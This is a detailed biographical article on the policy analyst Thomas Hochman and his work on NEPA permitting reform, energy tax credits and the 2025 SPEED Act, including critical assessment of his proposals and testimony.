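# Thomas Hochman: career in permitting and energy policy

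## Education and early climate writing, to May 2024

Thomas Hochman is an American policy analyst who works on permitting, the government approvals that projects such as power plants and pipelines need before construction can start. Until July 2026 he led energy and infrastructure policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank on technology and government, formerly called Lincoln Network. In 2025 he campaigned for the SPEED Act, a bill to narrow federal environmental reviews and the lawsuits over them. The House of Representatives passed it that December. He began writing about climate change as a student, when he wanted the United States to put a price on carbon.

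His known posts are:

- Fellow at Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer lobbying group, as an undergraduate (years unknown)
- Research associate at FAI, by April 2024
- Policy manager at FAI, probably at some point between spring 2024 and mid-2025
- Director of infrastructure policy at FAI, by July 2025
- Director of energy and infrastructure policy at FAI, by spring 2026
- Non-resident senior fellow at FAI, from July 2026

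Most of these dates mark when someone described him by a title, which may be well after he took it up. American Compass, a conservative think tank, introduced him as a research associate in an Earth Day podcast episode, *The Future of American Energy with Thomas Hochman*. The episode's page links to a November 2023 essay, which suggests that the episode is from Earth Day 2024 and that he held a title at FAI shortly before he moved to Washington that May. The title "policy manager" comes from an undated biography for The Federal Newswire's podcast, *The Lunch Hour with Federal Newswire*, and from a magazine's author page.

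On the *About* page of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), its staff call themselves "builders, hackers, and scholars". They want to bring policymakers and technologists closer together by making policymakers better stewards of innovation and teaching technologists and company founders enough about how government works to improve it. FAI works on energy, infrastructure, innovation, governance, national security and education. It publishes research papers, signs coalition letters and holds events.

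### How a NEPA review runs

Much of Hochman's later work concerns the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before deciding. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA* traces the dispute over the law to a single sentence, which requires a "detailed statement" of those effects. An agency that has properly described the harm an action would do may still go ahead with it. Congress never defined "detailed", and some of the earliest statements ran to fewer than ten typewritten pages. They have since grown much longer, mainly because of litigation.

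A review starts with a federal action, which may be the government's own project or a permission that a private developer needs, such as a right-of-way for a transmission line across federal land. The agency then works at one of three levels. The quickest is a categorical exclusion, which covers classes of action that the agency has already found to need no individual study. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a shorter review that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further. If the agency expects significant effects, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, the longest form, which compares alternatives. The public can comment on a draft of the statement.

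Opponents of the decision can then sue. In this judicial review, the court examines whether the agency followed the law, not whether the project is a good idea. A plaintiff may argue that the study missed something or that the agency chose too low a level of review. The New Atlantis' *We Don’t Need This Much Permitting* gives the example of an activist group that challenges a transmission line because the Bureau of Land Management wrote an assessment where the group wanted an impact statement. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can cancel the approval, which stops the project, or order remand without vacatur, which sends the faulty review back for correction while the approval stays in force.

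Lawsuits over large projects are common. The same article cites Stanford research on several hundred major transport and energy projects with environmental studies from the 2010s. Opponents took more than a quarter of them to court before development, almost always with a NEPA claim. Solar projects were challenged most often, at almost two-thirds, followed by pipelines at half and wind farms at over a third. These rates are a poor guide to the many routine actions that pass under a categorical exclusion, but they explain why people who want more clean energy might take an interest in environmental procedure.

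Some people outside the political right share the complaint. In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, a proposal for the Brookings Institution, Liscow (2025) blames NEPA for a significant part of the cost and slowness of American building, and says the green energy transition has suffered as a result. Liscow proposes limiting litigation at the end of the process in return for fuller and more inclusive planning at the start. In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the long-standing regulations that told agencies how to apply the act. City Journal pointed out that a future president could easily reverse that, so people who wanted lasting change looked to Congress.

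### University and Citizens' Climate Lobby

Hochman has a degree from the University of Vermont, but his biographies differ on the subject. In 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) listed it on its *Thomas Hochman* page as a B.S. in Mathematical Sciences. A conference biography from the Center for a New American Security, also titled *Thomas Hochman*, has the same wording. By spring 2026, FAI listed the degree as a B.S. in Statistics with honours. No source explains the difference, and none of the biographies gives a graduation year.

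An earlier source, republicEn's podcast episode *EcoRight Speaks Season 4 Episode 12*, describes Hochman in his second year as an honours student working towards a B.S. in Mathematics. republicEn is a group of conservatives who favour action on climate change. The host introduced him as a "conservative fellow" at Citizens' Climate Lobby and said he had pitched himself for the show, which guests rarely do. The episode was about the link between climate change and energy security. He discussed similar topics on another podcast, Climate Changers, in the episode *Climate and National Security with Thomas Hochman*.

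Citizens' Climate Lobby sends volunteers to talk to members of Congress and works hard to reach both parties. *Lobbying Congress for Bipartisan Climate Action* (Durgin, 2024) described a day in June 2024 when 1,000 volunteers held 442 meetings. Another podcast, Reversing Climate Change's *Citizens' Climate Lobby's carbon fee and dividend bill*, featured a second young conservative from the group, outreach fellow Daniel Palken, and covered a lobby day for conservatives.

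Its main proposal is a carbon fee and dividend. The government charges a gradually rising fee on carbon where fuel is extracted and returns all the money to households. An opinion article in the Arizona Daily Star set out the two standard objections to taxing fossil fuels, which are that higher energy prices handicap American firms and fall hardest on people with low incomes. The dividend is meant to address the second objection. To address the first, supporters propose a carbon border adjustment, which charges imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, so that foreign factories that pay no carbon price at home cannot undercut American ones that do. Steve Valk, writing for the group before the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, suggested that such charges might close the gap between what countries had pledged to do about climate change and what was needed.

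### From a carbon price to permitting

In his first known article, *Liberal Internationalism Cannot Solve Climate Change*, Hochman took up this idea and argued for it from national self-interest. He started from the premise that countries have reasons not to commit to cutting emissions, and that a warmer world will have winners as well as losers. If so, appeals to common purpose will not achieve much. He wanted Congress to pass a carbon price with a border adjustment, and warned that a passive United States would let its rivals take advantage. He also admitted that carbon pricing, though well regarded by policy specialists, was "a distinctly heavy lift in American politics". The article has no firm date. On The National Interest's *Paris Agreement* page, which lists the magazine's stories on the subject, it appears between a piece on the fifth anniversary of the Paris accord and one on the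 COP27 summit, so it probably dates from between late 2020 and late 2022. His biographies from this period also name The Washington Examiner as an outlet, but no article of his there has been found.

Hochman's fullest early text is *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, published in the fall 2022 issue of The New Atlantis and co-written with Nate Hochman, a National Review fellow with the same surname. They wrote that the decline of nuclear power in the United States was "chiefly a story of unfavorable economics and poor regulation", disputing the view that public fear had killed it, though they agreed that fear had played a part.

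The paper's economic section begins in the 1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse sold utilities finished nuclear plants at fixed prices far below cost, expecting costs to fall as they built more. Costs did not fall, and the manufacturers lost more than a billion dollars and dropped the offer after four years. Utilities still believed the old prices and kept ordering, under contracts that made them pay the actual cost. Once they understood this, orders to the two firms collapsed from 115 between 1970 and 1974 to 13 between 1975 and 1978. The paper calls the underlying problem a negative learning curve. Solar modules became 99.6 per cent cheaper between 1976 and 2019, whereas French reactors cost 2.4 times as much per unit of capacity in 1990 as in 1974. Conventional plants are complicated, and builders lose their skills when they stop building or keep changing the design.

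In this account, NEPA made a bad position worse. Plants of the fixed-price era had received construction permits within a year. After NEPA, permits had to wait for lengthy environmental assessments, just when the industry was desperate to cut costs.

The authors gave more space to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors under rules written for large, custom-built plants. Those rules are a poor fit for small modular reactors, which can be built from standard parts made in a factory. NuScale Power needed three and a half years to get the commission's safety certification for its design, and had to apply for seventeen exemptions, including one from a control-room staffing requirement meant for much larger reactors. Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, an analyst they interviewed, said the commission has an incentive to avoid a meltdown but none to get plants built. The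 authors also blamed environmental groups, and states such as California whose renewable energy targets exclude nuclear power.

Their evidence is stronger on cost than on regulation. They acknowledged that the 115 orders, which came in NEPA's first five years, ended once the true price became known. France gave its industry stable, favourable rules and a single state-owned operator, but costs still climbed. The estimated cost of NuScale's first project had doubled from three billion dollars to six, and exemptions from staffing rules do little to explain that increase. They accepted that faster approval might have helped only at the margin, and thought a full revival might well stay out of reach. They expected that the country would probably either import its reactors or see its nuclear industry wither away while natural gas powered the grid.

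Taylor Dotson, who had co-written an earlier essay on nuclear power for The New Atlantis, found even this too hopeful. The magazine published their debate, *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?*, on 28 December 2022. Dotson praised the history in Hochman's essay and agreed that the industry had scaled up its reactor design faster than it could learn from it, but doubted that enough had changed since then to justify optimism about a revival.

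One passage of the nuclear essay connects the carbon price to permitting. It argues that nuclear power is promoted as a response to climate change, and that its economics are unlikely to work unless the cost of climate damage is counted. A carbon price would count that cost. The essay adds that climate change has a deadline, so an investor who cares about emissions has little reason to put billions into a plant that will not run for ten years. Regulatory delay therefore drives off the people most inclined to pay for clean power. On this reasoning, slow approval is itself a climate problem, whatever happens to the price of carbon.

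A year later, Hochman wrote an essay entirely about permitting for the policy journal American Affairs. FAI also posted it on its own site, as *It's Not Just NEPA* (2023), on 20 November. He opened with industrial policy, citing supply chains that failed in the pandemic, oil shocks, China's hold on critical materials, and the money the Biden administration was putting into American industry. He argued that environmental law stood in the way of this building. Democrats had found that reviews held up their climate agenda, while Republicans had long thought the laws duplicative, too strict and easy to politicise. He called the permitting bills then before Congress "a promising start" but rejected the common description of them as an overhaul. As his title indicates, he thought reform had to reach beyond NEPA to other environmental laws.

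By then, climate change was no longer at the front of his argument. It was the problem to solve in the National Interest article and the main reason to want reactors in the nuclear essay. In the opening of the American Affairs essay, it appears as the Democrats' reason for wanting reform, alongside a Republican one. National strength is a concern in all three. The examples are first rivals who gain from American inaction, then Germany's dependence on Russian gas, then China's grip on materials. This continuity makes the change of subject look gradual, but Hochman left no account from these years of his reasons for it. His frank remark about the politics of carbon pricing is weak evidence of them, because he made it in an article that still urged Congress to pass the policy.

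In another article, *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?*, Hochman turned from the case for building to its politics. He called "time to build" a great idea but doubted that either liberals or conservatives really wanted it. The New Atlantis lists the article without a date and describes him as a policy manager, so he may have written it during his time in Washington. By July 2025, his FAI biography listed American Affairs, The Hill, National Review, The New Atlantis and the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies as publishers of his work. It no longer listed The National Interest or The Washington Examiner, and it did not mention Citizens' Climate Lobby.

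## First year in Washington, May 2024 to July 2025

Hochman graduated on 19 May 2024 and moved to Washington. In *One Year in DC* (2025), which he published on the anniversary, he attributed much of what followed to timing. Within months, Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and "ideas I cared about suddenly had room to move". The AI boom made energy a bigger subject in the capital, and the 2025 budget fight opened tax credits and federal loan programmes to negotiation. He ended up working on all of these.

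FAI had already taken Hochman on as a research associate in the third quarter of 2023, to help with research papers and podcasts (*Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023*, 2023). Its later letters to supporters date his promotion more closely than his biographies do. The *Quarterly Update, Q3 2024* (2024), sent around early October, still lists him as policy manager, and the *Quarterly Update, Q4 2024* (2024), sent on 18 December, lists him as director of infrastructure. He therefore became a director within seven months of leaving university.

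### Subsidies, states and the politics of building

Hochman's first big essay after the move, for American Affairs, was about the drawbacks of relying on tax credits to support industry. The Biden administration's infrastructure laws supported industry largely through these credits, which cut a company's tax bill when it builds or makes something the government wants. He argued that if Washington was going to keep investing trillions in industry, it would have to ask "not only what to fund, but also how to fund it". Less than a year later, he was campaigning to save several of these credits.

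*Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?* appeared in the fall 2024 issue of The New Atlantis. The "abundance agenda" is the idea that the country should make it much easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Hochman wrote that more politicians in both parties now wanted to build, but that underneath, "the same old political divisions appear". He thought people should therefore expect less of the agenda.

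Hochman published a third piece in the Oxford Energy Forum, according to his biography on the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, a later project of his. The article probably came out before the end of 2024, because the Federal Newswire biography that calls him policy manager already lists the Forum's publisher, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. The article's title and argument are unknown.

His longest work of 2024 was *The State Permitting Playbook*, a guide for state legislators that FAI released on 12 November. He pointed out that states issue more than 75 per cent of the permits that federal law authorises. State legislatures can therefore reduce many of the delays that people blame on Washington. The guide covers state versions of NEPA, state endangered species acts, and how states carry out the federal Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. It makes recommendations for 32 states, which he chose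 for their record of supporting regulatory reform, so the list favours states likely to act over those with the worst permitting problems. FAI built an accompanying scorecard that gives states letter grades.

He also wrote a memo on how federal, state and local rules combine to affect on-site gas plants for AI data centres. Some developers want to build these plants to power their computers directly, without waiting for a grid connection.

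### Green Tape and the NEPA figures

Hochman's newsletter, Green Tape, seems to have started around the end of 2024. FAI's 18 December list of its staff's Substacks did not include it, and its earliest known post, *NEPAstats* (2024), is from 29 December. In the following months Hochman wrote in Green Tape about the new NEPA guidance, the Pentagon's energy needs and the chances of getting permitting changes into the budget bill. FAI reposted the openings of many Green Tape pieces on its own site.

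*NEPAstats* is a collection of numbers from several recent studies on how long reviews take, how many pages they run to, how often they end in court and what they cost. Hochman said he wanted "punchy NEPA data" on hand when he introduced people to the law or argued with the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, on Twitter. He warned that the studies disagree on basic facts, including how many environmental impact statements agencies prepare in a year.

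The figures most often at issue concern how long environmental impact statements take. *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that often works with FAI, put the median at 3.5 years and the average at 4.5. The average is higher because a quarter of statements take more than six years. These long reviews may matter more to developers than the median, because nobody can tell at the outset which projects will face them, and investors need to know when they will start earning. The institute also pointed to projects that developers never propose because of this uncertainty, and a count of finished statements can't include those projects. Such counts also leave out the two quicker levels of review.

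### Rewriting the NEPA rules

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its NEPA regulations and issue new guidance within 30 days. Hochman and a colleague at the Institute for Progress published a paper on what the guidance should contain. On 4 February 2025, he explained the thinking behind it in *How to Rewrite an Environmental Law in 30 Days*.

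Hochman asked readers to picture a line running from more burdensome rules to less burdensome ones. As reformers move toward the less burdensome end, their reading of the law eventually becomes so aggressive that a court will probably reject it, leaving them back where they started. He argued that they should stop just short of that point. In 2024 the Supreme Court had ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so he concluded that the safest rules would be those closest to the words of the statute.

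Congress had changed those words in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. Hochman admitted that he and other reformers had dismissed the changes at the time as "a nothingburger". He thought they had looked small because the council's regulations gave them almost no effect, and that without those regulations the amended text gave agencies a clear mandate to review less.

He set this out in full in a chapter of *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a collection of proposals that FAI, American Compass, the Institute for Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation published together in May 2025. He argued that the council had spent decades stretching NEPA beyond what Congress wrote, and that loose definitions of a few terms had exposed projects to years of delay and lawsuits. He proposed new definitions, based on the 2023 wording, for three of those terms, each of which governs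 a decision about how much review a project gets. He attached a mock guidance memo that the council could issue.

Take a hypothetical battery factory on the site of an old steelworks, with a federal grant for a tenth of its cost.

An agency must first decide whether NEPA applies, which depends on whether there is a "major Federal action". The council's old rules covered actions "potentially subject to Federal control", but the 2023 act requires "substantial Federal control and responsibility". Hochman turned this into a two-part test. The agency must have real discretion over the project, and it must be heavily involved, either by paying more than about 25 per cent of the cost, by supplying something essential to the outcome, or by using federal powers such as eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of land. The agency awarding the factory's grant has discretion, since it can refuse the grant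 or attach conditions. But the grant covers only a tenth of the cost, so the factory needs no NEPA review unless the agency is heavily involved in one of the other two ways.

Suppose the grant covers 40 per cent. NEPA applies, and the agency must decide whether a categorical exclusion fits. The 2023 act defines these as classes of action that "normally" have no significant effect, whereas the council had also made agencies consider cumulative effects. Hochman proposed interpreting "normally" to mean that a whole class should qualify if more than about 70 per cent of similar past projects ended in a finding of no significant impact. He would also automatically exclude projects under five acres, expansions of less than 20 per cent and building on land already disturbed by development. The steelworks site meets the last condition, but the agency would still check for unusual problems, such as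 critical habitat.

On untouched ground, and without a good enough record for similar plants, the factory would need at least an environmental assessment. NEPA requires a full impact statement only for a "reasonably foreseeable" significant effect. Hochman would count an effect only if it is likely, the federal action is its proximate cause, and the agency has legal responsibility for it. For the causal test he drew on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that NEPA does not make an agency responsible for everything that would not have happened without its decision. Lithium mining abroad to supply the factory would not count, nor would water pollution that a Clean Water Act permit already keeps to an acceptable level. The loss of a large area of habitat on the site could still require a statement.

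The two numbers are the weakest part of the scheme. The mock memo reports that 95 to 99 per cent of environmental assessments already end in a finding of no significant impact, so a 70 per cent threshold would let through nearly every class of project that now gets an assessment. Some of those findings may also depend on changes that developers made because of the assessment. Hochman's answer was to ask agencies to explain why the pattern would continue, for instance because standard safeguards or other permits prevent the harm.

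Hochman took the 25 per cent figure from rules on company ownership. The 2023 act exempts projects with "no or minimal" federal funding, and a judge might well doubt that a fifth of the cost of a billion-dollar plant is minimal. By his own reasoning in February, that kind of reading of the act could force reformers to start over. However, the memo treats both numbers as defaults that an agency may change if it gives reasons.

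Agencies also don't have to follow the council's advice. In November 2024 a federal appeals court concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that the council had no power to issue binding rules, so each agency would have to adopt the definitions itself and defend them in court. The memo suggests that agencies might briefly discuss disputed effects, such as greenhouse gases from burning a pipeline's fuel, even where they believe the law does not require it. That is sensible legal advice, but it brings back some of the paperwork the reform is meant to remove. Cautious agencies will keep writing extra pages as long as opponents can sue easily, and guidance cannot change who may sue. The SPEED Act, which Hochman supported next, tried to limit the lawsuits.

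FAI told supporters in its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2025* (2025) that the council's first guidance reflected Hochman's two-part test. That may be right, but the 2023 act already exempts non-discretionary decisions and requires substantial federal control, so government lawyers could have reached something similar without him.

### The fight over energy tax credits

Republicans spent the first half of 2025 writing a budget bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. They needed savings, and the Biden-era energy credits were an obvious source. Three of these credits mattered most to Hochman's campaign. Section 45U supports existing nuclear plants. Sections 45Y and 48E support new low-emission power of any kind; 45Y pays for electricity produced, and 48E pays part of the cost of investment.

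The campaign began by defending the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which finances large energy projects and had backed the reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. On 14 April, in a *Letter of Support for LPO* (2025), a coalition asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to protect the office's staff and lending power. The signatories included an electricians' union, nuclear companies, the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions and American Compass. Hochman wrote that day that he had "joined" the letter, while FAI later said he had led it.

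In mid-May the House tax committee approved cuts to the 45U and 45Y tax credits, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Nuclear power 'dead in its tracks' with House GOP tax bill*. Hochman and Pavan Venkatakrishnan of the Institute for Progress replied in the Washington Post with *House Republicans Are About to Wreck Trump's Nuclear-Powered Dream*. Addressing Republicans, they wrote that Trump wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity and that his own party was about to remove the loans and credits that would pay for it. They asked Congress to keep loan guarantees and "transferrable tax credits". Companies can sell transferable credits, which is important for a young reactor firm with no profits and so no tax to reduce.

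Hochman then led a letter to Senate leaders on 3 June, the *Coalition Letter Supporting Baseload Tax Credits and Loans* (2025). The signatories asked them to leave the three credits unchanged, including their phase-out dates and the right to sell them. They also asked them to keep the loan office's unspent "credit subsidy", the money that covers the expected cost to taxpayers of its loans. They claimed that each dollar of this subsidy brings in about ten dollars of private finance.

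The letter supported nuclear, geothermal, hydropower and storage, and did not mention wind or solar. Groom, who covered it for Reuters, reported that Trump and other Republicans disliked the credits for rewarding power that varies with the weather. The coalition accepted their preference for steady power and argued that steady power needed the credits too. Many signatories stood to gain, including the reactor developers Oklo and TerraPower and the geothermal company Fervo Energy.

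Others also made similar arguments. Constellation Energy, the largest American nuclear operator, told a House committee on 12 June that the president's plans depended on the credits and on Energy Department funding, Axios (2025) reported. Two weeks later Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican in charge of energy spending in the House, told Axios (2025) that the loan office was "perhaps the best" vehicle for new nuclear power. Given so much pressure from the industry and within the party, it is hard to say how much difference one think tank's letters made.

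Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July. The act kept the 45U tax credit. It also kept 45Y and 48E at full value for nuclear, geothermal, hydropower and storage projects that start construction by the end of 2033, but cut off new wind and solar much sooner. Companies could keep selling the credits. The coalition did less well on loans. Congress took back the loan office's unspent subsidy from the 2022 climate law, though it put one billion dollars into a reworked lending programme.

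All this is in tension with the 2024 American Affairs essay. Hochman even published "America's Industrial Comeback Depends on the 45X Tax Credit", about a subsidy for making energy components, in RealClearPolicy that spring. He did not explicitly explain how the two positions fit together, but they are compatible if he thought credits were a poor tool in general but worse to withdraw from companies that had already planned around them. The June letter relies on the second point, stressing financing and plans that run for decades.

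### A bargain over permitting

The budget act also changed NEPA slightly. A developer who pays 125 per cent of a review's expected cost now gets a deadline of one year for an impact statement or 180 days for an assessment. The act could not do much more because it passed through reconciliation, which Senate rules limit to taxing and spending. A larger reform would need an ordinary bill and 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats.

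Hochman took up that problem in *Charting Out the New Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform*, published around early July. He wrote that while energy specialists fought over tax credits, Congress had started work on the surface transportation bill, usually called the highway bill. The existing highway programmes were due to expire in 2026, so lawmakers would have to pass a bill, and a permitting deal inside it would be much harder to defeat than a standalone one.

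He based his terms on what each party could accept. Republicans controlled Congress, so much of the bill would have to feel like theirs. But he did not think they could write it alone and then win over seven Democratic senators, because party leaders negotiate the highway bill and would want something both sides could claim as their own. Democrats would need reforms to electricity transmission. New long-distance lines are the usual way to bring wind and solar power to cities, and a single state can delay one. Republicans would accept transmission reforms only in return for significant changes to NEPA and "very likely something else".

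This turned the abundance essay into a negotiating plan. In 2024 he had kept his hopes modest because the parties had different reasons for building. Now he accepted those differences and asked what each side would trade. The trade was uneven, since Republicans would get NEPA reform and something else unspecified, while Democrats would get only transmission. He also assumed that the highway bill would be the first realistic chance for a deal, but the House moved sooner with the SPEED Act, a separate bill.

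## The SPEED Act campaign, July to December 2025

On 25 July 2025 Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, introduced the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act, or SPEED Act. The bill largely followed his 2024 draft, which Democrats had widely panned, according to Axios' *House Natural Resources chair introduces permitting overhaul* (2025). This time he had a Democratic co-sponsor, Jared Golden of Maine, one of the party's most conservative House members.

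### What the bill would change

Under the bill as introduced, an agency reviewing a project could consider only the effects that the project proximately causes, meaning those linked to it closely enough for the law to treat it as responsible. The agency could not consider effects that are speculative or separate in time or place. The Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects* gives the example of an oil or gas project, where a review may now count the carbon released when customers burn the fuel.

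MacGregor (2025), in *Legislative Hearing on 3 Bills*, a staff memo to the committee's Republicans, describes this as putting into law the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Court held unanimously in May 2025 that an agency need not consider the effects of separate projects if it judges them remote. The bill goes further than the ruling, because it would forbid the agency to consider those effects, and further than Hochman's mock guidance memo of that month, which left agencies room to discuss disputed effects.

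Under the bill, federal grants, loans and other financial help would no longer trigger a review by themselves unless the agency has "complete control and responsibility over the effect of the action", a phrase quoted in *Written Testimony of Robert L. Glicksman* (2025). Hochman had put the threshold at about 25 per cent of a project's cost. The hypothetical battery factory with a 40 per cent grant would come under NEPA by his test, but not under the bill unless it also needed something else from the federal government, such as a permit.

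Opponents would have 150 days, instead of the usual six years, to file a NEPA claim after the agency made its decision public. Only people who had commented on the project during the public comment period could sue, and only over the issues they had raised. They would also have to show that they would suffer "direct harm" if the agency did not address their comments. Nobody could challenge the creation of a new categorical exclusion in court.

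A judge who found a review faulty could only send it back to the agency, with instructions and a deadline of no more than 180 days, and the approval would stay in force meanwhile. Courts can already order this remedy, called remand without vacatur, when they think it suits the case, but the bill would make it the only remedy for a NEPA violation. To get it, a plaintiff would have to prove that the agency "abused its substantial discretion" and would otherwise have reached a different decision.

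The bill would also let an agency rely on a state or tribal review instead of doing its own, if it found that the review met NEPA's requirements. And the agency would not have to consider research that came out after the developer applied.

### Hochman's verdict and the coalition letter

On the day Westerman introduced the bill, Hochman said it matched nearly all the recommendations in his "Grand Bargain" article, published earlier that month. He had doubts about letting state reviews replace NEPA.

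The match is weak evidence that Hochman shaped the bill. Westerman's 2024 draft came before the detailed NEPA proposals Hochman published in February and May 2025, and both men built on the 2023 amendments. The bill also covered only part of the bargain Hochman had described, because it did not address electricity transmission.

Transmission came back in a coalition letter of 4 September to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, which FAI published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letter of Support for Permitting Reform* (2025). The signatories made three demands:

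- NEPA reform on the lines of the SPEED Act, with reviews that concentrate on direct and significant effects, reasonable deadlines, faster court cases and more use of categorical exclusions.
- Changes to the Clean Water Act's certification process, in which a state can block or attach conditions to a federally approved project that may affect its waters. The signatories wanted states to look only at direct effects on water quality.
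- A quicker and more predictable process for approving transmission lines, with better planning between regions. Only customers who benefit from a line should pay for it.

In July, Hochman had expected Republicans to want "something else." That may be the Clean Water Act demand, since pipeline companies have long complained that states use certification to stop projects they dislike for reasons unrelated to water quality.

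Seventeen organisations signed the letter, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Data Center Coalition, the Institute for Progress, the Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA) and the American Council on Renewable Energy. Hochman's June letter on tax credits had left out wind and solar, but a renewable energy group and oil producers could both sign this one because each wanted quicker approvals. Hochman wrote that he had "joined" the letter. IPAA titled its copy *Permitting Reform Coalition Letter with the Foundation for American Innovation*, naming no other organisation, which suggests that FAI had a larger part in it than most signatories.

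The letter's main statistic is a poor comparison because it sets the 2.2-year average for highway reviews in the 1970s against almost four years for all impact statements now. MacGregor's memo gives a recent figure of more than seven years for highways alone, which would have made the slowdown look worse.

Hochman also appears in a list of supporters that the House Natural Resources Committee circulated. His statement there repeats two sentences of the coalition letter and calls the bill "an essential step toward comprehensive permitting reform".

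### Testimony on 10 September

The committee held its hearing six days after the letter. Hochman sat on the first panel with Jeremy Harrell of ClearPath and Nick Loris of C3 Solutions, two conservative clean-energy groups that also backed the bill. The Democrats invited Robert Glicksman, a law professor at George Washington University and co-author of a leading treatise on NEPA, who opposed the bill.

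The committee had also asked Hochman to speak on H.R. 573, a smaller bill that would require the White House Council on Environmental Quality to publish yearly figures on NEPA lawsuits and on the length, cost and duration of reviews. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, entered into the record Hochman's "NEPAstats" post, in which he had complained of poor data. Westerman added a sequel about wildfires, according to POPVOX's *Legislative hearing* (2025). *Legislative hearing* also lists written answers that Hochman sent to members afterwards.

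*House Natural Resources Full Committee Legislative Hearing* (2025), a set of notes by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, paraphrases Hochman's spoken answers. The notes sometimes credit remarks to the wrong person. In one exchange, they attribute criticism of the bill to Loris, who supported it, and that criticism matches Glicksman's written testimony. The notes are a fair guide to what Hochman argued but not to his exact words.

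Wittman asked Hochman how NEPA affects the local projects that members of Congress fund in their districts. Hochman replied that someone from a public works organisation had recently spoken of avoiding federal dollars by any means necessary. He said communities needed the money but were forgoing it to avoid NEPA, and that the bill's funding exemption would solve this. One anecdote doesn't establish how many towns do this, but they have an incentive to, because a modest grant can trigger federal review of a project that would otherwise need none.

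Tom Tiffany, a Wisconsin Republican, asked how many projects never begin. Hochman said that reformers call these the "dark matter of NEPA". His examples were geothermal and solar projects that would suit federal land but that nobody proposes because the review is so difficult to get through. The Institute for Progress had also pointed out that the statistics miss such projects, and the notes contain no estimate of how many there are.

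He was less careful about the delays that can be measured. According to the notes, he agreed that projects are commonly stuck in NEPA review for more than ten years. Only a quarter of environmental impact statements take more than six years, so reviews of more than ten must be much rarer. He also attributed the 29 years it takes to develop an American mine to permitting, but that widely quoted figure covers the whole period from the discovery of a deposit to production, including exploration, financing and construction.

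Hochman said that permitting had to keep up with data centres' demand for electricity. He told Westerman that permitting was one of the AI industry's chief concerns because companies feared they would not get enough power. Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition, who spoke on the second panel, said that solar was the fastest way to supply data centres while gas turbines were hard to get.

Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, asked each witness to name the most important change Congress could make. Hochman chose narrower judicial review. Harrell also put the courts first, while Loris named the 150-day limit and letting agencies make minor corrections. Hochman's choice addressed the main weakness of his earlier proposals for guidance, which could not limit lawsuits.

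The evidence on lawsuits can support either side. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, cited a study of 387 NEPA cases from 2013 to 2022 by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that favours permitting reform. Agencies won about 80 per cent of the cases, and lawsuits over impact statements took 4.2 years on average. Supporters of the bill conclude that most suits only cause delay. But the 80 per cent success rate also means that courts were already deferring to agencies before *Seven County*. The bill's limit on remedies would apply only to the cases agencies lost, in which a judge had found a real fault.

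### Objections and replies

Glicksman's most serious objection was that courts would lose the power to halt projects. Agencies take NEPA seriously partly because an injunction would stop the work. He argued that if an approval stays in force however bad the study is, agencies have little reason to do the study well, and a developer may finish building before anyone corrects it.

He also doubted that plaintiffs could win at all. Because NEPA governs only procedure, an agency can always claim that a better study would not have changed its decision. The "direct harm" rule has the same flaw, since an agency can read a comment, accept that it is right and go ahead anyway. *SPEED bump?* (2025), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, comes to the same conclusion and notes that Justice Scalia rejected a similar test for deciding who has standing to challenge a review. Bob Dreher,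 a retired environmental lawyer on the second panel, suggested changing "would" to "might", so that a plaintiff need only show that the agency might have decided differently.

Hochman's replies were mainly about access to the courts. He told Pete Stauber, a Minnesota Republican, that 150 days was achievable for people who wanted to sue, and that the bill would not affect their right to sue under other environmental laws. He assured Tiffany that environmental reviews would continue. Those answers address the fear that communities would have no legal protection left, but not Glicksman's point about incentives, because a duty to write a review means little if nothing happens when the review is bad. Loris came closer to addressing that point when he said that sending a review back lets the agency fix small errors and gives opponents less reason to sue. This remedy works well for small errors,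 but the bill also applies it to large ones.

Some of the criticism aimed at the bill and its sponsors also applies directly to Hochman's own proposals. Glicksman called proximate cause notoriously vague and expected it to cause confusion. Hochman's May chapter relied on the same concept, though judges already knew it from earlier NEPA cases. Glicksman also objected to excusing agencies from an impact statement whenever significant harm is "not likely". He said this would exempt a project with a 49 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Hochman had also proposed counting only likely effects, with no lower threshold for very severe ones.

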